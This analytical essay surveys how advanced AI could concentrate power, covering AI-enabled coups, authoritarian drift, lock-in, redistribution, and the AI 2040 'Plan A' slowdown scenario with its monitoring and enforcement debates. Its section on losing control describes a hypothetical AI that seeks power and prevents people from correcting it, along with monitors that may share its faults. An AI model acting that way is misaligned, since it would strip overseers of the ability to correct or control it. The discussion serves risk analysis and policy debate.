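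One promising answer is to make AI refuse unlawful orders. The software could require approval from a court or parliament before AI soldiers acted inside the country, and every copy would follow the rule. Drago and Laine accept that code can restrict an army more tightly than social norms do. But an AI army would also need fewer people to go along with orders, so they are unsure whether coups would become easier or harder overall.

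Uniform software is also a danger, because someone who secretly changed an AI army's instructions could change them for every copy at once, whereas a plotter has to win over many human soldiers. The protection therefore depends on letting several independent institutions inspect the AI before it replaces the soldiers. Armed forces may also dislike machines that can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that if a weapon is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey, people should ask whether to build it at all.

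An elected leader may already have many of the tools for gradual repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) found that AI systems in democracies as well as dictatorships have features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised personal data and weak oversight, and that these features do not require advanced AI.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Their AI could behave unpredictably, break the law or undermine the regime, and automation could leave many citizens unemployed and angry. This would not necessarily help citizens, who might end up with an unstable dictatorship instead of a stable one, or with AI that nobody controls.

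### Losing control to AI

The argument that AI itself could take power assumes that companies will build AI that plans and acts better than people. Companies cannot yet reliably give AI exactly the aims they want. Most aims are easier for an AI to achieve if it has more power, and harder if it is switched off, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Very capable AI with the wrong aims would therefore have reason to gain power and prevent people from correcting it, and it might succeed.

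Critics reply that companies shape an AI's aims by training it on human writing and rewarding it for being helpful, so those aims may be limited or include respect for rules. They add that other AI systems could monitor it. But an AI's good behaviour while people can still correct it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not, and the systems monitoring it might share its faults if their training was similar. The disagreement is largely about how well training carries over to situations that nobody can safely test.

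AI could also become more powerful than people without harming them. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses "disempowerment" mainly to mean perpetual oppression or extinction, according to an exchange with a critic. Showing that AI will outdo people at most things does not establish that either will happen, because the AI would also have to want something incompatible with human freedom or survival.

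These dangers can make one another worse. A comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to take power for them and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars between smaller states could also make governments more willing to give AI sensitive information and more freedom to act, though it says this link still needs testing.

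The remedies can also conflict. Keeping the most powerful AI in a few laboratories makes it easier to guard but also easier for a few people to misuse. Spreading it widely makes a monopoly less likely but, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, makes dangerous uses harder to monitor.

### The case for broadly shared power

People who expect a better outcome can argue that as output per person grows, it takes a smaller share of output to give everyone a given standard of living. If output per person rose tenfold, a tenth of it would be enough to give everyone today's average output per person. The owners of the machines could keep the rest and still be far richer than now. They might agree to share to avoid unrest, or because they did not want others to starve.

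Drago and Laine doubt that a very rich society would choose to end poverty. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions in inequality came from mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. But ending poverty in such a society would not require a large reduction in inequality. Distributing a tenth of output would leave the owners almost as far ahead as before. The history is therefore stronger evidence that inequality would persist than that people would be denied a comfortable minimum income.

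*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that a minimum income also has to keep up with growth. If a law grants everyone a fixed dollar amount equal to a quarter of average income, and average income then grows by 10% a year, the grant will be worth less than 4% of average income after 20 years. If the law links the grant to average income from the start, recipients do not have to bargain for every increase after they have lost most of their bargaining power.

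Voters could pass such a law now, and they would still have the legal right to defend it after losing their jobs, but that right would not guarantee the law's survival. A study that von Knebel cites found that once a democracy starts to become more authoritarian, it avoids breakdown only about one time in five. That figure covers only democracies already in decline, so it is little evidence of how often healthy ones start to decline, but it suggests that voters should act before the decline begins.

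Voting could also continue while AI steered the voters. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, political scientist David Altman imagines an AI that shapes public opinion about migrants, drafts a legally sound proposal for mass deportation, and organises the signatures to put it on the ballot within days, possibly without breaking any law. But the same abilities could help ordinary citizens. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026), from The Digitalist Papers, gives the example of a challenger who can't afford advertisements or a large team of volunteers.

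AI could also help citizens between elections. A tenants' group could use it to read every contract its city signed, find overpayments and prepare a legal complaint. If AI gets cheaper as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, almost anyone will be able to afford such help. However, Genewein and colleagues add that people may still need the most advanced models in contests with an opponent, and Duvenaud expects governments to keep those models for themselves. Cheap AI may therefore be more useful for checking public accounts, if the government publishes them, than for negotiating with a ministry that has better AI.

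Spreading ownership early would give people a claim that does not depend on their work. A government can end a grant by stopping the payments, but it would have to openly confiscate shares that millions of people hold. This makes abuse harder but does not prevent it, since courts might still fail to protect the shares. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar case for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. It weakens its case by claiming that most people in oil states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, but its point about timing does not depend on that.

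### How speed affects the outcome

In a short transition, a small lead could become a decisive one. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals when AI makes research ten times faster. If it stays six months ahead, its AI will be ahead by what used to be five years of progress. The company might then have much better cyberweapons or military plans than anyone else. Its rivals could still catch up by copying or stealing its methods, so a lead in research does not guarantee political power.

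Lawmaking would probably not speed up as much as technology. If technology advanced ten times faster, a law that took two years to pass would take effect after what used to be 20 years of progress, and the machines it was written for might be obsolete. There would also be less time to spread ownership. A public fund that bought 1% of a country's shares each year would own 5% after five years and 50% after fifty. Coups are therefore more dangerous in a short transition, and so is AI with the wrong aims, because companies would have little time to find its faults before giving it important work.

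A long transition gives people time to notice mistakes, vote out the governments responsible and copy countries that did better. It also gives their political power time to erode gradually. If taxes on work supplied 80% of a government's revenue at first and their share fell by one percentage point a year, no single budget would look alarming, but after 70 years they would supply only 10%.

People have the most bargaining power early in the transition, when they have the least to complain about. If they wait until most of them have lost their jobs, they will have a stronger grievance but can no longer strike. A slower transition helps only if people use their influence while they still have it, or if they have rights that they keep after losing their work.

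People may act early because they can see the change coming. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting advanced AI, possibly before it arrives. Fear of losing their jobs could unite voters behind a public fund while companies still need their labor. It could also lead to violent conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost out to it.

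On balance, a longer transition looks safer. A society that is slowly losing control still has chances to reverse course, whereas people might have no way to remove a ruler whose army needs no human soldiers. But this is true only if elections and courts keep working for most of the decades the transition takes.

### Could the result become permanent?

Powerful regimes have always ended eventually, because rulers grew old and died, foreign powers invaded, rebels rose up, or new technologies or ideas made old institutions obsolete. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask which of these causes would remain after AGI. AI could let a regime store many exact copies of its founders' aims and use loyal systems to carry them out. If the regime also dominated the world, it would face no foreign enemy. They argue that it would be technically possible for such an institution to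 last for millions of years or longer.

William MacAskill compares this to interpreting a constitution. American judges must now work out how to apply a document whose writers died long ago. With AGI, a country could preserve something close to the writers' judgment and consult it on every new case. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists other ways the future could become fixed, including a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first people who do not age. He is not very confident that any of them will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

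The distribution of property could become fixed. Drago and Laine imagine a society in which nobody can rise through work because AI does everything better. A family might then owe its position to an uncle who had worked at OpenAI before AGI, much as aristocrats owed theirs to an ancestor who fought in the right battle. Even if everyone lived comfortably, people born without capital would have little chance of changing society.

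Critics doubt that anyone can predict effects over such long periods. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses the common objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out". Holden Karnofsky, whose case for the importance of this century relies partly on lock-in, called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century lock-in*. At the time, he had only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which provides much of the missing support, though it is not independent of his notes.

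In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson objects that even a power that ruled all of Earth would not last forever, because it would meet competition from aliens in about a billion years. That is too distant to help the people living under it, so his other objection matters more in practice. MacAskill wants civilisation to be able to limit competition between values so that one culture does not crowd out the rest, but an institution strong enough to do that could itself become the permanent power.

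Lock-in also requires more than concentrated power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why every means of correction would fail. AI could explain that failure if a single regime with reliable AI ruled the world and had no rivals. The explanation is much weaker if there are several powers, each with AI it does not fully trust.

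Forethought's collection *Better Futures* proposes explicitly temporary commitments. Governments could, for example, agree on how to divide the resources of space, with the agreement lapsing after 20 years unless they renewed it. This would keep an early mistake from becoming permanent by default, as long as no country had become strong enough by then to ignore the expiry date.

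## Scenario studies and the political choice of speed

Companies decide when to train new AI models, and governments could stop them. Yet most forecasters treat the speed of AI progress as outside human control. The AI Futures Model, for example, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a longer transition is safer, people may try to arrange one.

### What a scenario can show

A scenario study is a detailed story, or a set of stories, about how the future might go. Planners use these studies to find out whether a policy would still work if the world didn't turn out as they expected.

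The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five such stories. For the first edition, the office chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, and gave each two extreme outcomes. It judged 13 of the 32 possible combinations plausible, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. In the current edition's "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows and job losses stay within certain sectors, while in "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. Officials can use the two scenarios to consider whether a policy such as a retraining scheme would help in both.

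The office assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. It also leaves out any action the British government might take, so that officials can test their policies against each scenario.

Writing a scenario can expose gaps in a plan, because the author has to decide what happens next. A scenario is poor evidence that its events will happen. If it depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Yet every added detail makes the scenario easier to picture, and so easier to believe.

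### From *AI 2027* to Plan A

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* (2025) as a prediction, not a recommendation, and gave it two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American company keeps going to stay ahead of China, and superintelligent AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops in time to build AI it can trust, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

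Kokotajlo and five others published the AI Futures Project's sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2030, and the American election of 2028 is largely about AI. The next president chooses Plan A, a deal with China that delays superintelligence until 2040, rather than race ahead, sabotage other countries' projects, use America's lead for safety work or try to shut AI development down.

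Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The scenario therefore tests whether a wise American government could succeed, and offers little evidence about whether there will be one.

### How the delay would work

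The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to break it. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments would first order these firms to supply only licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that data centres use. By the proposal's estimate, this would find 98.5% of them. Each country would keep its chips in data centres that the other could inspect.

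Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise together. They would have to publish their training methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. In the mid-2030s, the limit would stop rising once AI was about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres and watched by AI from other companies, would then work on making superintelligence safe.

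If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy the computing power that the cheater had added since signing it. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada. Each could then destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's home territory.

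Alexander gives several reasons for reaching the plan's goals within a decade or two. Treaties lapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years. The missing 1.5% of chips might let a secret project reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and methods keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually do what now takes a giant data centre.

Treaties have a more mixed record than Alexander's examples suggest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but it has not stopped every country that wanted a bomb. Once AI was trustworthy enough to help keep the peace, Alexander would accept a much longer wait for superintelligence, even until 2100 if the AI advised it.

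### An economy that doubles every year

Plan A limits how intelligent AI becomes, but the number of AIs and robots keeps growing. Kokotajlo thinks this artificial workforce could double once or twice a year, because its size depends on how fast factories make chips and robots. If it started out doing 1% as much work as people and doubled every year, it would match them in less than seven years and do ten times as much about three years later.

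In the scenario, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then limit the number of chips and robots and make companies pay for permits, so that the economy doubles no more than roughly once a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. For comparison, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 even if AI progress was rapid.

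The permits pay for a "citizens' dividend". According to Alexander, it rises 64-fold, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If output doubled each year, it would only quadruple in that time, so the economy would have to produce at least $400,000 per person in 2033 to afford the 2035 payment. The United States now produces about $90,000 per person. The dividend therefore depends on several years of explosive growth before it begins.

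Many readers doubt these figures. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the economics too optimistic, but thinks the case for a deal holds even if growth is much slower. This seems right, since the deal is mainly meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, which could be dangerous before it made anyone rich.

Kokotajlo expects society to change more slowly than output, because people will still think at their usual speed. He also guesses that if AI stopped improving today, the next 20 years would still bring changes as large as those the internet brought, as businesses learned to use existing AI.

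### Who would own and decide

Private companies would still own AI, but more companies, in more countries, would have the best models. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's computing power, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Publishing training methods would also make it harder for a company or a president to give AI secret loyalties.

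Most citizens would depend on the dividend for a very high income. They would have no job to bargain with, and their governments would control the permits that funded the dividend. Kokotajlo hopes that honest AI advisers would help voters notice and resist a loss of power. He claims that Plan A would spread power more evenly than the other plans, but not that it would spread power more evenly than today.

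In this scenario, people make the important decisions until 2040, then give AI control over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons. Presidents would still decide ordinary policy, but AI would refuse to help with a coup or an unprovoked nuclear attack. This would protect people from a bad ruler, but if the AI turned out to have the wrong aims, nobody could take the weapons back.

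The authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

### Would the deal hold?

Computing power would build up during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which Mowshowitz credits to Tom Davidson, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The essay uses the plan's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

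| Year the deal fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2033 | 100 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours |

These times are probably too short, because something else, such as the time needed to test a new model, would set a minimum. But even an explosion lasting a month would give inspectors little time. Each country might also be tempted to cheat first for fear that the other was about to.

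The threat to destroy a cheater's computers may not be believable either. A country that carried it out would lose its own data centres when the cheater struck back. To prevent rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the economy. A president who hesitated for a few days might be too late. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, partly because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade countries to give them up.

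Others think no deal would get that far. Some critics Mowshowitz quotes doubt that China would sign an agreement that kept it behind, or that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a frightened American government would not simply take over the companies.

The writer Ramez Naam calls the plan a "recipe for authoritarianism", despite its good intentions. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that kind of criticism. Governments can track specialised chips without watching people. But Kokotajlo also suggests letting AI auditors search citizens' private data for signs of terrorism and report only whether they found any. He thinks this could replace more intrusive surveillance, but citizens would have to trust the government not to look at anything else.

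The most important disagreement is whether superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who thinks it is far away should oppose Plan A, because the plan would then have real drawbacks and no real danger to prevent. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure and suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both camps more open to a slowdown. Evidence could then settle part of the argument, though a fast intelligence explosion might come before unemployment rose.

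Some people want a much longer delay. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather stop development, because he expects people and AI working together on safety to reach wrong answers and press on. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant estimates that strict limits on computing power alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Counted from 2030, that delay would end between 2045 and 2060, whereas a wait of 50 to 100 years from now would end in 2076 at the earliest.

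### When people act on a forecast

Plan A depends on leaders acting on a forecast before it comes true. Jedlička's paper on the "social singularity", published in August 2026, examines what happens if whole societies do this. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A forecast of superintelligence could likewise attract investors who help make it come true, or frighten voters into stopping the work.

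Besides conflict over jobs, AI companions could strengthen the reaction. People might become attached to them and defend them, or feel controlled by them and rebel. Early decisions could be hard to reverse, like the British parliament's 1846 decision that settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks.

Jedlička's examples of revolt are weak evidence for the effect of anticipation, because the Luddites and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s attacked machines that employers were already using. The atomic bomb is a closer match. Scientists urged the American government to investigate it because they feared Germany would build one first, so anticipation made the technology arrive sooner.

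The theory is also hard to refute, because it allows upheaval to stop AI, redirect it or, if a government crushes the protests, strengthen the people already in charge. Jedlička acknowledges that it does not predict when anything will happen. But he counts protests and regulatory delays as a social singularity only if they are powerful enough to change the course of AI's development, use or governance.

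### The political response in 2026

People inside the industry made some of the most prominent calls for restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

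Amodei became more specific in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He opposes a general pause but proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

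That 90-day wait would matter more as progress sped up. If each new generation of AI took six months, the wait would stretch it to nine. If AI had cut the time to one month, the wait would stretch it to four, and ten generations would take more than three years instead of ten months, provided the rule applied to every one. The delay could make an intelligence explosion much easier to manage, but it would not postpone one by half a century.

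On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The two companies agree that some limit is needed but not on how to measure it, and a limit can't be enforced if nobody can measure it.

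*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules to protect them from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf, by contrast, objects that the industry should not be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

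A company's motives do not show whether a rule is good. Expensive tests could keep small competitors out, but the proposed wait would probably hurt the leader most, because others could catch up in the meantime.

The November elections may have made legislation more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concludes that AI decided few races outside some local ones, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well. A strong law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

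Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that people must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).

The companies also began to argue over whether to keep people in control. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, then argued for keeping people in charge. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished letting AI drive a car from letting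 it govern. Plan A favours letting AI govern, though only after years of safety work, so even people who want to slow AI down disagree about where the slowdown should lead.

None of these proposals had measurably slowed AI by early December 2026. Mowshowitz refers to actual slowdowns earlier in the year, after Anthropic developed its Mythos model, but METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in October as it used to. By Jedlička's standard, there was much anticipation that year but no social singularity.

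### Why rivals keep going

AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them", according to US vice-president JD Vance, quoted in a September TechRadar article. The companies may be sincere. Each might prefer that they all delay new models, but still refuse to delay alone. Suppose two companies each have $10 billion in yearly sales. If both delay a new model by three months, neither loses customers to the other. If only one delays and a fifth of its customers leave, it loses $2 billion in yearly sales.

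A government can solve this problem within its own borders by making every company wait, but it can't make foreign companies wait, and whoever gets superintelligence first might gain a decisive military advantage. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but that policy aims to slow a rival rather than AI as a whole.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies largely build on American advances, so slowing the Americans would slow them too. If he is right, the United States could safely slow down somewhat before it had a treaty. The argument is weaker if Chinese researchers would soon make the same discoveries themselves, and their incentive to do so would grow if American companies stopped making them first.

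A treaty would remove the need to guess, but only if each country could check what the other's chips were doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and Kokotajlo's group puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion. For a president to sign such a deal in 2029, someone would have to start building the equipment by about 2027, before either country had agreed to use it.
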